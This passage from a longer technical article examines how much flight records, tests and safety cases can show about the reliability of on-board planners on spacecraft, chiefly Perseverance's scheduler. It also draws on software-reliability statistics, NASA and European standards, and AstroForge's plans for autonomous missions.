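Flight records can show errors that every ground test missed, because the spacecraft and its surroundings are real. EO-1's late recording command was found this way. But few spacecraft have carried an on-board planner, and most of their operators have published little about how often the planner went wrong.

### The planners that have flown

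*Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) lists four missions that used an on-board planner before Perseverance. Two of them, IPEX and ASTERIA, were small satellites that demonstrated new technology.

| Spacecraft | Planner | Period | Exposure | Reported trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Space 1 | Remote Agent | May 1999 | 48 hours | Deadlock in the executive, no fault in the planner |
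| Earth Observing One | CASPER | 2003 to 2017 | Over 12 years | About 25 anomalies by July 2005 |
| IPEX | CASPER | 2013 to 2014 | 14 months | No count given |
| ASTERIA | MEXEC | 4 to 20 September 2019 | 16 days | No count given |
| Perseverance | On Board Planner | Since 5 October 2023 | 656 sols by 25 September 2025 | Six anomaly reports about failed activities by March 2025 |

EO-1's anomaly count covers only the early part of its 12 years, so it does not give a failure rate for the whole mission. The number of failures also depends on what counts as a failure. If only the loss of a spacecraft counts, EO-1 had none, even though its planner worked from a faulty model in flight.

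Reich and Chien also listed two lunar missions scheduled for 2025, MoonRanger and CADRE. CADRE's rovers use the same planner as ASTERIA. *Planning, scheduling, and execution on the Moon* (Rabideau, Dhamani and colleagues, 2025) presents CADRE as a technology demonstration. Companies have also begun to try on-board planning in Earth orbit. SatNews reported one example in November, in *Ubotica Demonstrates Autonomous Onboard Satellite Scheduling for Maritime Surveillance* (2026). Such missions will improve the statistics only if their operators publish how many plans ran and what went wrong.

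### What the zero on Perseverance counts

According to Chien, Perseverance's planner had handled 384 plans covering 656 sols by 25 September 2025, completing 10,688 scheduling cycles and carrying out 11,864 activities. A plan here is the set of activities and constraints that the ground team sends up, and it covers 1.7 sols on average. Chien later reported over 400 plans and over 700 sols as of December 2025.

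Up to September 2025, no anomaly had made the team return to the old method of fixed timetables, though the team did sometimes use it. Chien makes an exception for solar conjunction, when the Sun lies between Earth and Mars and disrupts radio contact. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) lists a software update as another exception. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) limits the claim to normal planning, because the team also needs the old method when the rover is in safe mode.

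The safe mode exception could hide a serious failure. If a bad schedule sent the rover into safe mode, engineers would have to use fixed timetables during the recovery, yet they might not count this as a return to the old method. None of the three talks describes such a case.

People also decide whether to go back. Hazelrig and colleagues list the criteria the team considered, including long planning shifts, too many workarounds, and gaps in the simulation that checks commands. The threshold for heating was very low. The team would probably go back if it "even so much as looks at us weirdly".

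Heating caused problems, but the team kept the planner. Waldram counts 25 anomaly reports related to the new system between October 2023 and March 2025, out of 159 for the whole mission. Engineers caught most of the problems on the ground, but six reports concerned failed activities. Waldram attributes 3.5 of these to heating data, 1.5 to the planner's flight software and one to a process on the ground, apparently splitting one report between two causes.

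Scripts on Earth produce the heating data in the planner's domain model, and people still have to review the results by hand, which leaves room for mistakes. In one of the two software cases, the planner failed to schedule an activity. In the other, the team activated a plan in an unusual way, over the UHF radio link, and the rover rejected the plan file. The proof of termination does not cover this kind of missing plan, because it begins with a plan the software has accepted.

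The failure rate depends heavily on which event is counted. The planner had handled 257 plans by 29 January 2025. Six failures in 257 plans is about one in 43, although this slightly overstates the rate because the anomaly count runs about seven weeks longer than the plan count. There were no returns to the old method over the same period.

Neither figure measures how many plans were wrong. A schedule could break one of the rover's real requirements without making an activity fail, and the error might go unnoticed.

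### Comparing the planner with fixed timetables

A single event can be informative when engineers understand why the planner made a difference. Verma, Maimone and colleagues describe one in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance’s First Extended Mission*. On sol 1250, near the coldest time of the year, part of the robotic arm took nearly 30 minutes longer to warm up than ground models or earlier flight data suggested. Under a fixed timetable, the arm would have tried to move while still too cold, and the activity would have failed. The planner waited, which saved both the arm activity and a later drive.

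The old method failed this way eight times between sols 142 and 777. Verma and colleagues report that the planner has largely eliminated the problem.

The planner also reduced the energy wasted when other equipment failed. On sols 942 and 947, faults interrupted the collection of a rock sample. The planner cancelled the heating and waking time that the rest of the activity would have needed, which each time saved about 1,000 watt-hours, or nearly 40 percent of the battery's charge.

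Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports an overall gain in science productivity of more than 10 percent. An informal analysis that Chien cites partly explains this gain. The ground team can mark activities as optional, and the rover performs them only if it has time and energy to spare. Over more than 300 sols, 96 percent of these activities succeeded, adding about 7.7 percent to the planned work.

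A planner that often failed to deliver a schedule would be very unlikely to produce these gains, so they are evidence against frequent missing plans. They are weaker evidence against wrong plans, because a schedule that runs a motor when it is slightly too cold might raise productivity for years before the motor wears out.

### From zero events to a failure rate

Suppose each trial has the same chance *p* of causing a failure, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is

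(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Statisticians set the upper limit for the failure rate *p* at the value that would make a clean record only 5 percent likely. Any higher rate would make a clean record even less likely. When *n* is large, this limit is close to 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

The result for Perseverance depends on what counts as a trial:

| Trial | Number without a return to the old method | 95% upper limit |
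|---|---|---|
| Scheduling cycle | 10,688 | 1 in 3,560 |
| Sol | 656 | 1 in 219 |
| Plan | 384 | 1 in 128 |

Even the smallest of these limits is not very reassuring. If the planner caused one return in every 3,560 cycles, it would cause an average of three in 10,688 cycles, and the team would still have a 5 percent chance of seeing none. A similar calculation for the six failed activities gives an upper limit of about one in 22 plans.

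The rover would need to run about 3 million cycles without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in a million per cycle. At 16 cycles per sol, that would take 187,500 sols, or about 280 Martian years.

The limit per cycle makes the planner look safest, but it is valid only if the cycles are independent, and often they are not. If the team sends up a plan with a wrong heating time, every cycle that uses the plan starts with that error. The average plan runs for about 28 cycles, but for this kind of error they count as one trial. The limit of 1 in 128 is then more reasonable, though even that may be too low, since operators reuse activities and heating data from one plan to the next.

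Some faults might appear only in a certain season. The record to September 2025 spans just over one Martian year and includes one winter. The rule of three doesn't work for a single trial, and the exact formula gives an upper limit of 95 percent on the chance of failure per winter. One successful winter therefore provides almost no statistical evidence about a fault that depends on winter conditions.

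### A changing rover with energy to spare

The rule of three also assumes that the failure rate stays the same, but the team gave the planner more freedom over time. According to Waldram, it could at first change the start times and durations of activities, but not their order. Later it could also reorder them and add optional ones. Hazelrig and colleagues give May 2024 as the date of the last feature the operators wanted, so thousands of early cycles did not test everything the planner now does. The team never switched on some other functions, including one that pauses an activity for a radio pass, so the flight record provides no evidence about them.

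The rover's surroundings and other software changed too. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perseverance climbed out of Jezero Crater in December 2024, over steep and slippery ground where many drives ended early. The rover began using new driving software on 8 August 2025. By 25 September, the planner had run with that software for about 47 sols, or about 750 cycles. The upper limit on the chance of a fault that arises only with the new software is therefore about 1 in 250 per cycle.

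People are also part of the system, because they write the constraints and check the heating data. Waldram explains that a specialist in the planner took part in the daily work for about the first six months. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people left the rover's robotics team between September 2024 and December 2025, reducing its size by more than half. A record built by one team may not hold for a smaller or less experienced one.

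One source of change has gone. By March 2025, according to Hazelrig and colleagues, engineers were no longer developing the planner's own flight code.

The planner has also had energy to spare. Verma and colleagues report that in the planner's first year, the battery's lowest charge was more than 12 percent above the minimum the team would have tolerated, a margin large enough for almost two hours of driving. Of 45 three-sol weekend plans, 35 ended with the battery above 90 percent and only one ended with it below 80 percent.

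The main reason is that the ground team's energy model is too cautious. Such a margin can hide a mistake in the planner's energy figures, as in the invented example of the rover's battery. The operators now hope to use more of the spare energy. If they do, the planner will work closer to the limit, where its earlier record is less relevant.

Nearly all these figures come from people at JPL who built or operate the planner. Even the paper by Verma and colleagues, which covers the whole robotics operation, was co-written by Stephen Kuhn, the planner's flight systems engineer. The team is fairly open about problems. Hazelrig and colleagues admit that it has yet to reconcile three power models, and that workarounds for heating have sometimes left negative margins. But the team decides which events deserve an anomaly report and which of those to blame on the planner. Outside reviewers could count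 wrong plans directly by checking a sample of past schedules against the rover's real requirements.

### Why testing alone cannot show a very low failure rate

In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered software whose failure could kill people, such as an airliner's flight controls. A typical target for such software is less than one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need about 340 years.

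Butler and Finelli also considered getting around the problem by having separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the others can outvote a faulty one. If three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, and their failures are independent, two will rarely fail together. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, and showing that the versions fail independently would take as much testing as showing the low failure rate directly.

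Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how confident a person should be after a period without failures. Suppose someone begins with no opinion about the failure rate, treating all values as equally likely. If the software then runs for a time *t* without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time *s* is

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

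The chance of another period of the same length without a failure is therefore only 50 percent. For Perseverance, that means another 656 sols without a return to the old method. The chance of ten more Martian years without one is about 9 percent.

### Replies to the argument

One objection is that engineers already have an opinion about the planner, because they know its design and have proofs and test results. Suppose they think there is a 10 percent chance that it contains a certain fault. If the fault would cause a failure once in 1,000 cycles, then 10,688 cycles without a failure reduce that chance to about 1 in 400,000. If the fault would cause a failure only once in 100,000 cycles, the same record reduces the chance only to 9 percent.

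A clean flight record is good evidence against common faults but very poor evidence against rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that earlier knowledge matters, but this strengthens their case, because anyone who is confident of a very low failure rate after a short clean record must have been nearly as confident before it and needs to justify that confidence in some other way.

Simulation could provide many more trials. A thousand copies of Perseverance's Workstation Testset could complete 3 million cycles in about 24 days. But every cycle would share the simulator's mistakes, as EO-1's tests did. Engineers would also need an automatic test oracle to judge the results.

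A spacecraft's planner does not have to be extremely reliable if other software catches its errors. Suppose a mission accepts a 1 percent chance that the planner will destroy the rover within ten Martian years, which is about 107,000 cycles. If every wrong schedule were fatal, the planner could produce one no more than about once in 10.7 million cycles. If on-board protection stops 999 out of 1,000 dangerous schedules, the planner can produce one in every 10,700 cycles. Demonstrating that rate would take about 32,000 independent cycles, or three Martian years, without a dangerous schedule. The rover had completed a third of that number of cycles by September 2025.

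Safety then depends largely on the protection, and somebody has to justify the figure of 999 in 1,000. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) proposed a way to do this for a checker simple enough that it may contain no faults. The chance that both programs fail on the same occasion is at most the planner's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the checker is imperfect. If the planner produces a dangerous schedule once in 3,560 cycles, and engineers estimate a 1 percent chance that the checker has any fault, the chance that both fail in the same cycle is at most 1 in 356,000.

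The method does not require the planner and checker to fail independently, because it makes the worst-case assumption that an imperfect checker fails whenever the planner does. A "perfect" checker must stop every dangerous schedule in the real world, so a checker with flawless code is not perfect if it takes its battery reading from the same faulty sensor as the planner. Flight records cannot supply the 1 percent figure, which has to come from proofs, reviews and tests of the checker.

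## How the evidence is combined into a decision to fly

No single kind of evidence is enough to justify putting a planner in control of a spacecraft. The proof that Perseverance's planner always terminates does not rule out a wrong number in a heating table, and the planner's flight record is too short to rule out rare faults. Engineers can combine these kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

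A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the rover will not drive with cold motors". Engineers divide this into smaller claims, explain why these are enough to establish it, and support each one with evidence, such as a test or a proof. They also list what they assume without proof, such as that the motor's temperature sensor works.

### A safety case with two branches

The illustrative case below does not come from any mission. Its main claim is that a planner can run a rover's normal activities without causing serious harm. This claim is supported by two branches, one for the claim that the rover will not carry out a harmful plan and one for the claim that a missing plan will not harm the rover.

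| Branch | Smaller claim | Evidence | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful plan | The requirements cover every serious hazard | Expert reviews, mishap reports | The reviewers have overlooked nothing important |
| Harmful plan | The planner's schedules meet the requirements | Functional tests, replayed plans, model checking of small parts | The tests and simulators resemble Mars closely enough |
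| Harmful plan | Other software stops any harmful schedule | Proofs and tests of the checker | The checker does not share the planner's false data |
| Missing plan | The planner answers in time | Termination proof, timing tests on the flight computer | Other tasks will not delay it more than they did in the tests |
| Missing plan | The schedule includes every essential activity | Tests with low power and late activities | Conditions will stay within the tested range |
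| Missing plan | Without a schedule, the rover reaches a safe state and holds it | Tests of the fallback from bad starting conditions | The testers chose the right bad conditions |

Flight records support both branches, but mainly against common faults.

The branches are connected, because a harmful plan that the checker blocks becomes a missing plan. Let *w* be the chance per sol of a harmful schedule and *m* the chance that the checker misses it. Let *q* be the chance that the planner delivers no usable schedule and *f* the chance that the fallback then fails. If the planner never fails in both ways on the same sol, the chance of harm per sol is

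*wm* + (*q* + *w*(1 − *m*)) *f*

Suppose *w* is 1 in 200, *m* is 1 in 100, *q* is 1 in 50 and *f* is 1 in 1,000, which makes the risk about 5 percent per Martian year. If engineers improve the checker so that it misses only 1 harmful schedule in 1,000, the risk falls to 2 percent. Missing plans now account for five-sixths of the remaining risk, so further work on the checker would achieve little and the engineers should improve the fallback instead. On a real mission, they would struggle to justify any of these numbers, but the formula still shows which ones matter most.

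The main published accounts of Remote Agent, Earth Observing One and Perseverance describe evidence for many of these steps, but none gives a complete safety case. The missions may have fuller arguments in their internal records. For Perseverance, the published evidence is weakest on the last step, the response to a scheduling cycle that returns no schedule.

### How Perseverance's planner won permission

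The Perseverance team gave its planner control in stages. In July 2022, according to Waldram, operators planned some observations and the planner carried them out on the test rover on Earth. In November, the team rehearsed a longer cycle of planning activities, running them on the test rover, examining the results and planning again. This rehearsal included the first drive under the planner's control.

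Three trials on Mars followed between May and July 2023. The first lasted about 30 minutes and used dummy activities that did not move any of the rover's mechanisms. The planner started activities early or late and aborted those that ran too long. The team also practised deactivating a plan. The second trial added radio passes, sleep and heating, but still used dummy activities. In the third, the planner controlled the rover for a whole sol and ran real engineering and science activities.

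According to Waldram, the trials were meant to show that the earlier test results, mostly from simulation, also applied to the real rover. Three successes are weak evidence of how often a planner fails. But the trials could have exposed a mismatch that appears every time, like the late recording command on Earth Observing One. The early trials also put little at risk.

The operators also had to be ready. More than 150 staff took part in seven training sessions, with over ten hours of material. From 2 to 14 August, the team held a readiness test with realistic staffing and deadlines, using the results of one sol on the test rover to plan the next. JPL had rarely, if ever, attempted such a test while also operating a rover on Mars. The team only partly met the objective of keeping the heating going during the handover from one plan to the next, but met all the others. Heating later caused most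 of the activity failures linked to the new system.

The planner took over on 5 October 2023 with a fixed order of activities, which limited how many ways a sol could go. Once operators trusted it, the team's top priority was to lift such restrictions. Hazelrig and colleagues report that the rover collected its first sample under the planner after only a week, although some people had expected sampling to be too complex and risky for it.

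The team never switched on some of the planner's functions because they were not useful enough to justify testing them and preparing operators to use them. Leaving them off also made it easier to argue that the planner was safe, since the team needed evidence for fewer functions.

Hazelrig and colleagues acknowledge that the planner entered use with the "highest level of open risk", while the old fixed timetables had been used for decades. The mission accepted this risk but kept the option of returning to the old method. Under the criteria for returning, a ten-hour planning shift was acceptable on the first day, but several single-sol plans in a row that each took more than eight hours would prompt a review. By March 2025, the team had qualitatively rated the planner's risk as equal to that of the old method.

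### What people check instead of the schedule

People check the commands in a fixed timetable and when they will run, but with an on-board planner they can check only what goes into the schedule and what the planner is likely to do with it.

Castano and colleagues designed such a process for their imagined Neptune spacecraft. Scientists rank their goals and no longer have to delete those that may not fit. Engineers then simulate many possible outcomes, group similar ones and look closely at any that approach a limit. If they find a problem, they change the goals and simulate again. After the flyby, another team works out what the spacecraft did and why.

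The Perseverance team also originally intended to simulate many outcomes, but according to Hazelrig and colleagues, it now simulates the most likely one and deals with problems as they arise. The operators' constraints rule out many possibilities. For instance, most cameras work only in daylight, and the team does not write plans that leave open whether the rover will drive or drill. The planner is also fairly predictable, since about nine in ten activities start as early as their constraints allow.

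Even so, checking the most likely outcome provides little evidence about unlikely outcomes, where a well-tested planner is most likely to fail. The team relies on the rover's other protections in those cases, which is reasonable because a rover can usually stop and wait.

People also need to know why an activity might be left out. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* notes that users can usually see which constraint is missing when the scheduler puts an activity in the wrong place, but that the cause is harder to find when an activity is absent. A ground tool called Crosscheck finds the cause by running the scheduler repeatedly on part of the plan. Suppose the sixteenth activity in order of priority does not fit. Crosscheck tries scheduling it with only the first seven. If it fits, the obstacle is later in the list; otherwise it is among those seven. Crosscheck halves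 the range each time and finds the obstacle in about four runs. It then looks for the smallest set of constraints that cannot all be met.

Some checks lead to automatic corrections. Chien describes one that applies to heated activities whose start time can move by less than 15 minutes. If heating takes longer than predicted, the planner might have to drop such an activity. The planning software therefore adds a helper activity that starts 20 minutes earlier, so the rover wakes and begins heating sooner. This uses extra energy to reduce the risk of dropping the activity.

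### What the rules require

*NASA Software Engineering Requirements* (NPR 7150.2D, 2022) sets the agency's general rules for software. NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022) covers checking that software and keeping it safe.

The strictest rules apply to safety-critical software. NASA classifies software this way if a hazard analysis shows that it could contribute to a hazard, controls a function involved in one, or protects against one. A planner that manages a rover's heating and battery would probably qualify, as would a program that checks the planner's plans.

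NPR 7150.2D requires safety-critical software to check prerequisites before it executes a safety-critical command, to respond to abnormal conditions in time to prevent harm, and to be able to put the system into a safe state. These rules apply to both branches of the safety case. The standard also requires tests to exercise every decision in the code and show that each condition can affect the result. Such tests can still miss a wrong number in a domain model, such as a heating time, because the code may process it in the same way as a correct one.

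NASA's rules cover many kinds of software, so each project must decide how many planning problems to test and how reliable its planner has to be. NASA's *SWE-022* requires the project manager to plan the safety work and, if required, independent verification. Projects can also add their own requirements, as Tashakkor (2024) notes in *Verification and Validation of the OS for NASA*. To relax the safety standard, a project needs approval from a Technical Authority, an official who oversees technical standards independently of the project's management. JPL has to follow the standard only as far as its contract specifies.

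The European space standards classify what a spacecraft can do by itself. The operability standard ECSS-E-ST-70-11C defines four levels of autonomy for carrying out a mission:

- **E1:** The ground controls the spacecraft, which can handle only limited safety problems alone.
- **E2:** The spacecraft runs commands that the ground has scheduled in advance.
- **E3:** It responds to events by adapting its operations on board.
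- **E4:** It pursues goals and replans when necessary.

Remote Agent fits E4, and Perseverance's planner comes close. A separate scale rates how a spacecraft handles faults. At F1, it can reach a safe state after a failure, and at F2, it can resume its mission. F1 may be enough for a parked rover, but a spacecraft entering orbit needs F2. These levels describe what a spacecraft can do, so an untested planner and a proven one could both be E4.

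*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) proposes two scales from 1 to 9 that address evidence, one for readiness and one for trust. The readiness scale measures how mature the software is. Level 6 requires tests with normal and abnormal inputs on suitable hardware, and level 8 requires the software to pass all formal tests, including stress tests. The trust scale starts with the designer's approval, moves on to testers and then operators, and ends with acceptance by the whole community of operators. High trust in immature software suggests overconfidence. A useful, mature system may go unused if trust in it is low.

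Level 9 of the readiness scale requires successful operations on several programmes, so no planner can reach it on a single mission. The scale sets no minimum number of tests or maximum failure rate. It is also inconsistent, because level 7 requires only early software prototypes, while level 6 already requires code that meets flight standards. Hobbs and colleagues present the levels as a starting point for discussion, so missions don't have to follow them.

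Even an official risk rating can be too coarse to help. On one NASA scale that Hobbs and colleagues reproduce, the lowest category covers every probability up to 20 percent, so the 5 percent and 2 percent risks in the example above would receive the same rating.

### How much caution is reasonable

Some engineers think planners have stayed off spacecraft partly because too few people have tested them in realistic conditions. Chien calls Perseverance's test campaign "critical" to getting autonomy onto a flagship mission. Hobbs and colleagues point out that testing in orbit is expensive and that mistakes there can be serious, which discourages missions from flying prototypes. The lack of test flights in turn makes planners harder to adopt, because operators are reluctant to use one that has not flown.

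Earlier Mars rovers show how long adoption can take. In 2007, engineers proposed an on-board scheduler and software for choosing science targets for the rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Hazelrig and colleagues report that the mission approved the targeting software but not the scheduler. The team for the next rover, Curiosity, considered a scheduler early in the design but did not adopt one. Cost or limited computing power, as well as concern about testing, may have influenced these decisions.

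Rejecting a planner can also waste a spacecraft's time. On Curiosity, activities took on average 28 percent less time than predicted, according to *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, so about 17 minutes of every scheduled hour could go unused.

The case for caution is that nobody can repair or quickly replace a rover on Mars. Hazelrig and colleagues give the first rule of operating one as "don't break the spacecraft". Suppose a planner makes a rover 10 percent more productive over its remaining ten years but might destroy it at a random time in that period. By a rough calculation, the mission would still gain on average if the chance of destroying the rover was below about 18 percent. Few managers would accept a risk close to this, because they also value samples already on board and discoveries that only this rover can make, and they know that their estimate of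 the risk may be badly wrong.

One compromise is to introduce autonomy late in a mission. Hobbs and colleagues note that teams are more willing to take risks after achieving their main goals. Opportunity had been operating on Mars for almost six years when it received the targeting software. This approach does not work for a spacecraft that needs its planner for a single flyby or to enter orbit on arrival.

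### A cheap spacecraft without ground commands

AstroForge, a California company that plans to mine asteroids, accepts far more risk. Snowden's *Odin't* describes its second spacecraft, Odin, which the company built in less than ten months for about $3.5 million. AstroForge gave the mission a 30 percent chance of success and launched it in February 2025 with several known problems, including a possible fault in deploying the solar panels. The company lost contact with Odin soon afterwards. At that price and those odds, a company would spend about $12 million per expected success. A series of risky launches could therefore make commercial sense, but NASA cannot take that approach with a flagship rover.

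AstroForge now plans a mission named Autonomy-1 for 2027. Wall (2026), in *'Without a single command from the ground'*, reports that a new AI control system, Solo, is meant to run the spacecraft in Earth orbit after it separates from the rocket. The spacecraft will send data to Earth, but the company does not intend to send any commands back. The company calls this a first, although DART also flew without ground commands in 2005 and failed to complete its mission.

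AstroForge plans to try Solo first on DeepSpace-2, an asteroid mission listed for launch in the fourth quarter of 2026 (AstroForge, *DeepSpace-2*). Solo will run in "shadow mode", receiving real data and making decisions that the spacecraft will not carry out. This could reveal many bad decisions without endangering the spacecraft, but engineers will not see how the spacecraft would have responded to Solo's choices or whether Solo could have recovered from its mistakes.

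Solo will run on top of AstroForge's existing flight software. Gialich's *Flight Software at AstroForge* describes how that software protects DeepSpace-2. Two simple computers manage power, heating and the radio, and can restart the more powerful computers. If power runs low, the spacecraft switches off everything it does not need to survive. The company runs software simulations for every code change, but has only one test rig with real flight hardware. If Autonomy-1 has similar protection, it may survive some of Solo's errors.

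Survival alone would not complete the mission. DeepSpace-2's safe mode keeps the spacecraft alive so that people can diagnose a problem and send a command. On Autonomy-1, the spacecraft would have to recover by itself unless AstroForge broke its own rule and intervened, which it could do only if it kept a working command link in reserve. Without that link, the missing-plan branch of the company's safety case depends entirely on the spacecraft.

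An inexpensive spacecraft can also harm others besides its owner. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a collision in orbit could create debris and lead to further collisions. AstroForge can accept the loss of its own spacecraft, but the owners of nearby satellites would share the risk of a bad manoeuvre. A spacecraft in Earth orbit therefore needs stronger evidence that its planner will not produce harmful plans than its price would suggest.
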